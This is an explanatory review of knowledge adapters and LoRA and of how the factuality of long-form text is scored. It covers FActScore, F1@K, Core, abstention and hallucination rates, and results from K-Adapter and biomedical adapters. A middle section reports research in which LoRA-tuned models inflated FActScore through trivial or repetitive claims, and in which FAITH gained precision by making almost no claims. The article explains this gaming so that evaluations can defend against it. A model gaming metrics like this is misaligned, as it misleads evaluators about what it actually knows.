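# Do knowledge adapters make the text that language models generate more factual?

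## How outside facts are added to a language model

A knowledge adapter is a small set of trainable weights that developers add to an already trained language model to give it new facts. The facts usually come from a collection of documents or a knowledge graph, a database that records how things relate to one another. Developers first used adapters to teach one model many tasks, because training a few million new weights takes much less computation than retraining hundreds of millions of existing ones and leaves the original model unchanged. The main alternative, which needs no training, is to have a program look up a relevant passage and place it in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers.

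### Facts inside the weights

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, either the next word in a passage or, in older models such as BERT, a word blanked out of the middle. It picks up facts through this training, without anyone entering them by hand, because they help with prediction. A model that has stored Dante's birthplace, for example, will do better at continuing "Dante was born in". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested models for such facts in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and counted a model as knowing it if the model could fill the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___", called a cloze probe. On a set of question-answering items, the largest version of BERT ranked the right word among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time,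 compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base compiled by a purpose-built extraction system.

Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's vector of numbers separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises work in which feed-forward parts behave like a lookup table, and gives a transformer's capacity as roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight.

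A language model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the missing word to check whether it had stored the fact, then asked about the fact in several wordings and in both directions to check whether it could recall it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them unless they were allowed to reason before answering. Facts trained into an adapter are subject to the same problem.

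When a language model fails to recall a fact, its output rarely looks different from when it succeeds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They use a model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, and prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a date is right if it has not learned that birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also attribute such errors to benchmarks, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and so reward guessing.

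In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge to warn the reader.

### Picking a label, giving an answer, writing a page

Most tests of factual knowledge require less of a model than writing does. In a classification task, the model picks from a fixed list of answers. PubMedQA, for example, is a set of biomedical research questions that allows only yes, no or maybe. A short factual question is harder, but it still specifies which fact to supply. A prompt for free-form text, such as a biography or a report, may name only a topic. The model then chooses which claims to make and how many. Any of these claims can be wrong, but the model can also stay accurate by writing very little.

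ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured part of the difference. They wrote five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics and put them to 16 models, first one at a time and then all five in a single long query. Almost every model did better on the separate questions. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, and errors ran in streaks: after three misses in a row, the chance of getting the next fact right dropped from 45% to 24%. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion weights, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the strongest systems. On the other hand the long query still listed the five facts it wanted, which an open request for a biography would not do.

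### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced the design that most knowledge adapters descend from. Inside a transformer, each word travels from layer to layer as a vector *h* of *d* numbers. The bottleneck adapter squeezes that vector down to a much smaller size *m*, applies a simple non-linear function σ, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to the original:

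$$h' = h + U\,\sigma(Dh + b_1) + b_2$$

Here *D* is an *m* × *d* matrix, *U* is a *d* × *m* matrix, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are small offset vectors. Training starts with *D* and *U* close to zero, so at first the module passes *h* through almost unchanged. Training changes only these new weights and a few normalisation weights, leaving the rest of the model frozen.

One module with a bottleneck of size *m* has 2*md* + *m* + *d* weights. In BERT-large, where *d* is 1,024, a module with a bottleneck of 64 has 132,160 weights. Houlsby and colleagues put one module after the attention part of each layer and another after the feed-forward part. This adds 264,320 weights to each layer and about 6.3 million to the 24-layer model, or 2% of its size. The adapted model averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, compared with 80.4 for a model with every weight retrained.

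A popular variant named after the researcher Jonas Pfeiffer keeps only one of the two modules and so halves the count.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the existing matrices instead of inserting new steps between them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix *W* and learn a correction to it, which they write as the product of two narrow matrices:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

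If *W* is *d* × *k*, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number that the developer chooses and α is a fixed scaling constant. *B* starts at zero, so the correction does too. The correction has *r*(*d* + *k*) trainable weights. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix at rank 8, that is 16,384 weights instead of about a million. Hu and colleagues usually adapt two matrices in each attention part, or 32,768 weights per layer. At rank 64, the same arrangement has 262,144 weights per layer, the same number as the pair of bottleneck modules without their offsets. Very low ranks were enough for the tasks they tried, though a large store of unrelated facts may need a higher rank.

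LoRA's practical advantage is speed, because once training ends a developer can add the correction into *W* and run the model exactly as before. Bottleneck modules remain as extra steps in the computation, and they added 20–30% to the running time when Hu and colleagues ran the model GPT-2 medium on one short input at a time. Hu and colleagues use the word "adapter" only for these inserted modules. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, uses the word for any method that trains few parameters and keeps them modular, so it counts LoRA as an adapter too.

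K-Adapter, one of the best-known systems built specifically for facts, keeps its modules outside the base model. In *K-ADAPTER*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT with 355 million weights, as the base model and attached modules at layers 0, 11 and 23. Each module takes RoBERTa's vectors at its layer, together with the previous module's output, and runs them through two small transformer layers of its own. The modules' output does not feed back into RoBERTa. The adapter's final vectors are concatenated with RoBERTa's, and the layer that handles the task uses both. Such an adapter has about 42 million weights, roughly 12% as many as the base model, which is large for an adapter.

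### Triples and retrieval

A knowledge graph consists of entities, relations and facts. Each fact is a triple like those Petroni and colleagues used, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Well-known knowledge graphs include DBpedia for encyclopedic facts, ConceptNet for common sense and UMLS for medicine. Triples are easy to check and count, but they leave out much of what a writer would want, such as dates, reasons, exceptions and how one fact relates to another.

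Retrieval works from text. Beforehand, a program cuts the documents into chunks and uses a separate model to convert each chunk into a vector, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe what happens when a question arrives:

1. The program converts the question into a vector in the same way and fetches the few chunks whose vectors lie closest to it.
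2. It inserts those chunks into the prompt alongside the question.
3. The language model writes its answer from the combined text.

Developers often instruct the model to indicate when the passages do not contain the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the whole procedure its name, retrieval-augmented generation, and reported that it produced more factual and more specific text than a comparable model without retrieval.

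### One fact by three routes

Suppose a model does not have Dante's birthplace, and someone wants it to.

Researchers could train the triple (Dante, born in, Florence) into an adapter. Vladika, Fichtl and Matthes (2024) do this with medical facts in *Diversifying Knowledge Enhancement of Biomedical Language Models Using Adapter Modules*. Their procedure would show the model "Dante" and "born in", with a separator between them, and leave out the object, "Florence". Training would adjust the adapter until the model gave "Florence" a high probability out of all the entities in that part of the knowledge graph. K-Adapter's training would instead show the model a sentence containing both Dante and Florence and train it to name the relation between them, so the adapter would never have to produce the word "Florence".

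Developers could instead train an adapter on a document, such as an encyclopedia entry that gives Dante's birthplace in its opening line. The usual training objective is next-word prediction, which gives every word of the entry equal weight. "Florence" is one word among hundreds, so the adapter can lower its training error a good deal by learning the style and vocabulary of encyclopedia entries without learning that word. Even a fact the adapter does learn may be hard to retrieve. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists two known limits: a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer questions about B, and models recall facts reliably only if the training text expressed them in varied forms. An adapter that has learned where Dante was born may therefore fail on "Which poet was born in Florence?"

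Another method is to leave the weights unchanged and put the entry in the prompt. The model then only has to repeat the answer, "Florence". The fact is available only while it is in the prompt, every question requires a new lookup and extra text to process, and if the search misses the entry, the model has to rely on its weights.

An adapter avoids those running costs, but nobody can open it to read or correct the line about Dante, and it has to be trained again for each new base model. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes another problem, which can affect stored memories in general. A memory can make accurate predictions by itself and still fail to improve the final output once those predictions are mixed with the model's own. In the paper's experiments, a memory trained on what a model does with retrieved evidence turned 21% fewer of the model's correct answers into wrong ones than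 a memory trained to imitate the lookup.

The routes differ most when the request is for a longer text, such as "Write a short life of Dante", rather than a single fact, such as "Where was Dante born?" A search on his name will probably bring up the entry, which covers his exile and his works as well as his birthplace. The adapter trained on triples has to produce "Florence" in the middle of a paragraph that looks nothing like its training examples. The model will also write about the exile and the works, and if no triple covered them, it relies on what it learned before the adapter was trained.

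### What the literature had tested by 2024

Fichtl, Vladika and Groh (2024) surveyed research on this in *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models*. They searched three databases for papers published between February 2019, when Houlsby and colleagues' design appeared, and January 2024, and kept 26 of 76 candidates. The number of papers rose from two in 2020 to eleven in 2023. The survey found the largest gains on question answering and text classification, including several biomedical benchmarks, and smaller gains on reasoning tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

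According to the survey, generative tasks other than dialogue were "rather unexplored". Of the 26 papers in its table, four deal with dialogue, one with summarising clinical conversations and one with correcting machine translations. Most of the others cover labelling, classification or extraction. Yet the survey's abstract says that models enhanced with knowledge graphs can achieve higher factual accuracy and reduce hallucinations, while its closing section lists better "factuality and informativeness of generated text" as a future use. The abstract's claim may be true, but the 26 papers had hardly tested it on text that a model composes freely.

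The review's search terms required the word "adapter", and it mentions LoRA only for completeness, so it could easily have missed work that used LoRA to train in facts without calling it an adapter. The models in its biomedical comparison are all relatives of BERT, which are designed to fill in blanks and provide input to classifiers, not to write long passages. Most of the evidence on whether adapters improve a model's writing therefore has to come from other work, much of it newer and done on models that generate text.

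## Scoring whether free-form text is factual and informative

A biography or a report has no answer key, so researchers usually split the text into single claims and check each one against a reference source. The share of claims that the source supports is the text's factual precision. A model can raise its precision without learning anything, by making fewer claims or declining some requests, so a reader also needs to know how many claims the text makes and how often the model declined.

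### Splitting a text into claims

Before claim splitting became common, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) scored text in other ways. One measure was the share of named entities, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Another was the share of texts that a second model judged to follow from sentences in Wikipedia. On 200 sample texts, these measures had correlations of −0.77 and 0.81 with one researcher's labels (the first is negative because it counts errors), but only −0.46 and 0.47 with a majority vote that also included two crowd workers. The entity measure would also miss errors that link a name from the article to the wrong event.

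Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, made the single claim the unit of scoring. Whole sentences were too coarse, because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in their data mixed supported and unsupported information. For a text *y* with a list of claims *A*, and a reference source *C*, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts it answers.

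Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist: "Ada Renholm was a Swedish chemist. She was born in Uppsala in 1874 and won a Nobel Prize." The text contains five claims, which a checker compares with her (equally invented) encyclopedia entry:

| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She was Swedish | Swedish | Yes |
| She was a chemist | Chemist | Yes |
| She was born in Uppsala | Uppsala | Yes |
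| She was born in 1874 | 1878 | No |
| She won a Nobel Prize | No mention | No |

The text's precision is 3/5, or 60%. A checker who marked only whole sentences would have to fail the second one, even though its birthplace is correct. The last row is a judgment call, because an entry that mentions no prize does not prove that she never won one. FActScore checks each claim against a chosen source and counts it as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or doesn't cover it.

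Min and colleagues first did the scoring by hand. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. One group of freelancers corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and another group labelled every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims counted against the model. The work cost $4 per biography. Where two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the model. ChatGPT scored 58% and the older InstructGPT 42%. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start, as ul Islam and colleagues also found in long answers.

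An automated checker finds Wikipedia passages that bear on a claim, and a language model reads them and judges the claim true or false. For each model tested, the best version of the checker came within two percentage points of the human score, but the best version differed from model to model. One version was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 for a search-based system. These scores are also averages over many claims, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Since an adapter can change how a model writes, the checker's errors may change too, even if the checker stays the same.

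### Raising precision without adding knowledge

Deleting the second sentence of the Renholm biography raises its precision from 60% to 100%, because the two remaining claims are both supported. Vagueness can also raise precision, since "She was born in the nineteenth century" is safer than a specific year. Repetition has the same effect. If the model keeps all five claims and adds five ways of saying that she was a chemist, eight of the ten claims are supported and precision rises to 80%. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores the same 60% as the original, although it has four times as many correct facts.

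Min and colleagues knew about the first problem and recommended reporting the number of claims per text alongside the score. In their automatic comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, used LoRA to deliberately inflate FActScore. They wrote a few sample biographies in two bad styles, one containing only obvious statements and the other repeating the easiest facts in new words. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, imitate each style for hundreds of people, and trained rank-8 LoRAs on the results. The tuned models then wrote this way when given an ordinary request for a biography. Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0% with the obvious statements and to 78.0% with the repeated facts. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2%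 after training on the obvious statements.

Their correction, Core, sits between the splitting and the checking and decides which claims deserve to count:

1. A separate model works out which claims imply which others. Core never keeps two claims if one implies the other, so "She was a chemist" and "She worked in chemistry" cannot both count.
2. Core compares each claim *c* with a list *H* of statements that are true of almost anyone in the category, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous". The claim's weight is −log *P*(*c* | *H*), where *P* is the probability of the claim given the list. A claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.05, and a claim with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6.
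3. Core picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to the rule in step 1 and a check that the claims really follow from the text. It drops any claim that the list already implies.

The checker then computes precision on the remaining claims. With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. The tuned GPT-2 fell to 0.7%. Core's scores depend on the models that judge implication and probability. Core can also lower the scores of ordinary text, as it did on medical questions, where Mistral's ordinary answers dropped from 83.4% to 71.3%. Because Core still measures precision, a biography with a single surprising and true claim would score 100%.

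The same thing could happen to a knowledge adapter by accident. An adapter trained on triples learns from thousands of short, plain statements and may carry that style into its biographies. A higher FActScore would then look like evidence of learned facts. Jiang and colleagues' LoRAs gained 24 to 29 points from style alone.

### Counting what a text leaves out

Recall should measure how many of the facts that belong in a text are actually there. But nobody can list every fact that an open-ended text ought to contain, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges. The common workaround comes from SAFE, a scoring program that Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 along with a set of test prompts called LongFact. SAFE looks up each claim with web searches. Its authors replaced the missing list of facts with a target number of supported claims,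 *K*. For a text with *T* claims, of which *S* have support:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If a text makes 30 claims, 24 of them supported, and the target is 48 supported claims, its precision is 24/30 = 0.8, its recall is 24/48 = 0.5, and its F1@48 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. A text with only 12 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 12/48 = 0.25, so its F1@48 is 0.40.

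The result depends heavily on *K*. With a target of 24 instead of 48, the first text would have full recall and an F1 of 0.89. *VERISCORE* (2024) counts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, leaving out opinions and advice. It sets *K* to the median number of claims in the texts under comparison, so adding another model to the comparison can change a text's score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that this changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical texts. Anyone comparing an adapter with its base model should fix *K* beforehand.

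F1@K does little about repetition. Here are three versions of the Renholm biography with *K* set to 5:

| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First sentence only | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Original plus five paraphrases of "She was a chemist" | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The score is sensible for the short version but too high for the padded one. Running Core first would remove the paraphrases and reduce the third version to the first.

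Off-topic claims cause a similar problem. Amatya and colleagues used a second model to discard supported claims that do not address the prompt. This lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking instructions, for every method that wrote long answers. They compared five published ways of training a model to be more factual, applying each to the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a rank-32 LoRA. None of the five puts new facts into a model, but they show how these scores can shift when a LoRA changes a model's habits. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies after the relevance filter, 0.372 against 0.283 for the base model. But it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, against 10.6 for the base model, and its F1@20 was 0.036 against 0.325. On the general instructions, FAITH often wrote no checkable claims at all.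 Its unfiltered precision there was 0.101 with empty texts counted as zero and 0.781 with them left out.

Newer measures try to replace the arbitrary target with a list of facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents relevant to the question, extracts facts from them, and measures how many of the relevant facts appear in the model's text. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes VeriFact, a 2025 method that also builds reference lists. The quality of such a list depends on the search that produced it, but the list can show that a biography of Dante never mentions his exile, which a target number cannot. Testers of an adapter can readily build the list from the documents it learned from.

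*ElementCheck* (2026) describes two other successors that change the splitting and checking steps. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the web search when it is already confident about a claim. DnDScore rewrites claims so that they make sense without the surrounding text, since nobody can check "She won it twice" on its own.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

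Splitting a text into claims seems to be the more reliable step. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated its text, and 13 needed more context to understand. But splitting is not very repeatable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same texts twice, fewer than half produced an identical list of claims both times.

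Judging a claim is harder, for people as well as models. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label 200 claims from the FActScore data. The automatic judge, GPT-5 nano, agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, and they agreed with each other on 78%. In *NewsBench* (2026), which covers claims about current news, agreement between experts was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported a phrase like "most states".

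So a good judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but its mistakes may be mostly wrong acceptances or mostly wrong rejections. Where Amatya and colleagues' two labellers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. The *NewsBench* judge also rejected too many valid claims. By contrast, Min and colleagues found in 2023 that most of ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge were accepting claims it should have rejected.

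A judge that rejects claims it cannot find evidence for is a particular problem for knowledge adapters, because people often train them on specialised or private documents that a web search may not cover. The adapter's new, correct claims would then count as errors, while the base model's more familiar claims would pass. The source matters even for ordinary biographies. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. Scoring an adapter fairly requires a reference source that includes its training documents.

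### Declining and guessing

FActScore leaves out the prompts that a model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by declining more prompts, without knowing more. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's precision was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure. On an even mix of the two groups it would average 48%, but it would score 80% if it declined to write about the obscure people. Many readers would still prefer a model that declined, since it would publish far fewer false statements.

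Scores of this kind therefore combine what a model knows with how willing it is to guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. But a model can also decline questions it could have answered. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 73.3%, but the models that declined these questions most often also tended to decline more often when the concept was real.

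Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, separate knowledge from guessing more carefully. Their benchmark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs, has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to decline than to be wrong. Another model marks each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Two of the resulting scores are:

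$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. If one answers 48 wrongly and declines 12, its hallucination rate is 80% and its index is −8. If the other answers 6 wrongly and declines 54, its rate is 10% and its index is 34. Similarly, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right in 2025, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. On the index, even a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models in the first comparison.

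Results from late 2026 show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. In November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet its hallucination rate was 59%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the benchmark in October according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), had a rate of 11%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *All evaluations*, was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can also reduce guessing without reducing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier model.

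Training a LoRA can also change how often a model declines to answer. Amatya and colleagues asked their base model 1,000 short factual questions. It declined 81.2% of them, got 3.4% right and got about 15.4% wrong. After FAITH's training, which uses short reference answers as its targets, the model never declined, and it got 4.9% right and 95.1% wrong. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the LoRA had improved the model. Training a knowledge adapter on question-and-answer pairs could easily have the same effect, because every question in the training data has an answer.

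### Truth and faithfulness

Everything so far concerns whether a text is true about the world, or at least agrees with a trusted source. Faithfulness instead means that a text sticks to a document the user supplied. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, call failures of factuality extrinsic hallucinations and failures of faithfulness intrinsic hallucinations. In one of their tests, the prompt asks for a biography of Oscar Wilde and supplies a list of claims that describe him as the physicist behind Schrödinger's cat, so a biography that is faithful to the prompt is false.

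Faithfulness is easier to score because the list of facts is finite. Precision is the share of the text's claims that match a supplied claim, and recall is the share of supplied claims that appear in the text, so no arbitrary *K* is needed. In He and colleagues' main setting, the model must use every supplied claim and add nothing. None of the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this in more than 30% of its texts. The standard is strict, since a single omission fails a text, and those models are now old. When the task allowed omissions but not additions, the best result was still no higher than 70%.

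For a knowledge adapter, the training documents can take the place of the supplied list. A tester can check the generated text against those documents to see whether the adapter learned them, and against current outside sources to see whether the text is true. The two results can differ widely. For example, an adapter trained on an old product manual may reproduce it perfectly but give wrong answers about the current version.

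Automatic judges also seem to do better when given the document. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on about 91% of factual consistency judgments.

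## What gains on classification and question answering show

Between 2020 and 2023, most researchers who trained adapters on facts tested them by having a model choose a label or mark a short answer, and they usually reported gains. Those gains may have come from the injected facts, but they may also have come from the extra weights, the additional training, or practice on a task that resembled the test. Even gains that come from the facts may not make longer generated text more factual.

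### K-Adapter's scores

Wang and colleagues trained K-Adapter's factual adapter on 5.5 million sentences covering 430 relations, selected from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences matched with triples from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. They kept RoBERTa's own weights frozen. As in the Dante example, the adapter was given both entities in a sentence and only had to name the relation between them, so it could do well by learning that "was born in" signals a birthplace, without storing where anyone was born.

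Wang and colleagues also trained a second adapter to predict which other word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. This task involves no facts about the world, so the grammar adapter is a useful comparison, though they did not intend it as one.

For each test they then froze the adapters and retrained RoBERTa, so the base model stayed fixed only while the facts went in. The tests were of three kinds:

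- Entity typing gives the model a sentence with a marked name and asks what type of thing it is. OpenEntity has six types and FIGER has 113.
- Relation classification is much like the factual adapter's own training. TACRED has 42 labels, one of which is "no relation".
- In question answering, CosmosQA offers four answers to choose from. SearchQA and Quasar-T supply paragraphs that a search has already found, and the model marks where the answer starts and ends.

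| Test | RoBERTa alone | Factual adapter | Grammar adapter | Both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEntity (F1) | 76.23 | 77.53 | 76.89 | 77.61 |
| FIGER (F1) | 77.83 | 80.42 | 79.18 | 80.54 |
| TACRED (F1) | 71.25 | 71.89 | 71.96 | 72.04 |
| CosmosQA (accuracy) | 80.59 | 80.93 | 80.76 | 81.83 |
| SearchQA (exact match) | 59.01 | 61.85 | 61.15 | 61.96 |
| Quasar-T (exact match) | 40.83 | 46.20 | 45.66 | 46.32 |

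F1 combines precision and recall as before, but over labels instead of claims. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference word for word.

The factual adapter beat RoBERTa on all six tests, by as much as 5.4 points on Quasar-T. But the grammar adapter gained 4.8 points on Quasar-T, and on TACRED it did slightly better than the factual one. So facts about the world probably account for little of the improvement in question answering. The strongest evidence that they help comes from FIGER, where the factual adapter gained 2.6 points and the grammar adapter gained 1.4.

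Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra weights alone could explain the gains. An untrained adapter scored 77.90 on FIGER, almost the same as RoBERTa. They ran this check only on entity typing. It also can't show whether the gains came from learning facts or from practice at reading relations out of sentences, because an untrained adapter has had neither. They used a single random seed, so a difference as small as the 0.6 points on TACRED may be due to chance.

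Wang and colleagues also tested K-Adapter on the cloze probes designed by Petroni and colleagues. RoBERTa's first guess was right 27.1% of the time on the T-REx questions and 4.8% on Google-RE, and K-Adapter raised these figures to 29.1% and 7.0%. BERT-large, with no adapter, scored 33.9% and 12.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT does better because of how it splits words into pieces. On both sets, switching the base model from RoBERTa to BERT-large improved recall more than training the adapter on 5.5 million sentences did.

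### Adapters trained on ConceptNet

Wold (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection*, trained adapters to fill in blanked-out words, the same kind of task that the cloze probe uses. For the training text, a program walked at random through ConceptNet, a common-sense knowledge graph, and wrote each triple as a short sentence: "possible is a synonym of possibility. possibility is a concept." The adapters added 2.1% to the number of weights in BERT-base, whose own weights stayed frozen.

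Wold tested the models on 29,774 cloze statements, also drawn from ConceptNet but worded a little differently. He counted how often the right word was among a model's top *k* predictions, for many values of *k*.

The first training set covered four relations, and only one of them, "is a", appeared in the test. The adapters lowered the scores of both BERT and RoBERTa on the whole test at every value of *k*, but raised them on the "is a" statements. Wold takes the rise as a sign that the method works, but only 5.7% of the concepts that the models had to supply appeared anywhere in the training data. The adapters may have mostly learned what sort of word tends to follow "is a", which would help with concepts they had never seen.

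For the second training set, Wold used the same 16 relations as the test, which raised the overlap to 36%. BERT's score on the full test then rose by up to 6.39% at large values of *k*, but changed little at *k* = 1, where the model's first guess has to be right. This matters for text generation because moving the right word from 400th place to 80th, though a real change in the model, would almost never put that word into a biography. Wold left text generation to future work.

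Wold used the training method from Retrograph, a 2020 project that evaluated ConceptNet adapters on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. BERT-base alone averaged 75.1, and the four versions with adapters, trained on ConceptNet or a related collection of common-sense sentences, averaged between 74.6 and 75.5.

The overall average hid a larger effect. GLUE includes a small diagnostic set in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and labels mark the kind of knowledge each pair requires. An example is whether "a meeting in Stockholm" implies "a meeting in Sweden". ConceptNet contains the triple (Stockholm, part of, Sweden). On a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, BERT scored as follows with and without the adapters:

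| Knowledge required | BERT alone | With an adapter (range of four) |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 10.3 | 17.3 to 25.6 |
| Named entities | 15.1 | 22.3 to 36.5 |
| Common sense | 29.0 | 24.4 to 28.5 |

This is better evidence for learned facts than K-Adapter's scores, because the gains appeared where the graph contained the missing fact. The common-sense items needed inferences about jokes or insincerity, which no triple supplies. But the project compared its adapters only with plain BERT, not with adapters trained on scrambled triples. The model also had to recognise a link between two places named in the input, which is easier than producing "Sweden" unprompted.

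### Biomedical adapters

Medicine has large, carefully maintained knowledge graphs, and several groups used them. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture-of-Partitions*, took 4.1 million triples about 302,332 entities from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary. They wanted the model to predict a triple's object from its subject and relation, but choosing among 300,000 possible objects at every step is expensive. Their method, MoP for short, gets around this:

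1. An algorithm divides the entities into 20 groups, keeping linked entities together where it can. Triples that cross between groups drop out.
2. Each group gets its own adapter, which learns to predict objects within that group while the base model stays frozen.
3. For each test, an additional layer learns how much to draw on each adapter for a given input. The adapters and the base model both continue to train at this stage.

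MoP was applied to three versions of BERT that other researchers had trained on scientific or medical text. The results were uneven on PubMedQA, where the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe. The table includes results for another system, KEBLM, from Fichtl and colleagues' survey. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Base model | Alone | With MoP, full graph | With MoP, 20 most common relations | With KEBLM |
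|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT | 57.38 ± 4.22 | 54.78 ± 2.96 | 54.66 ± 3.10 | 59.00 |
| BioBERT | 60.24 ± 2.32 | 61.82 ± 1.04 | 61.04 ± 4.81 | 68.00 |
| PubMedBERT | 55.84 ± 1.78 | 61.74 ± 2.54 | 62.84 ± 2.71 | Not reported |

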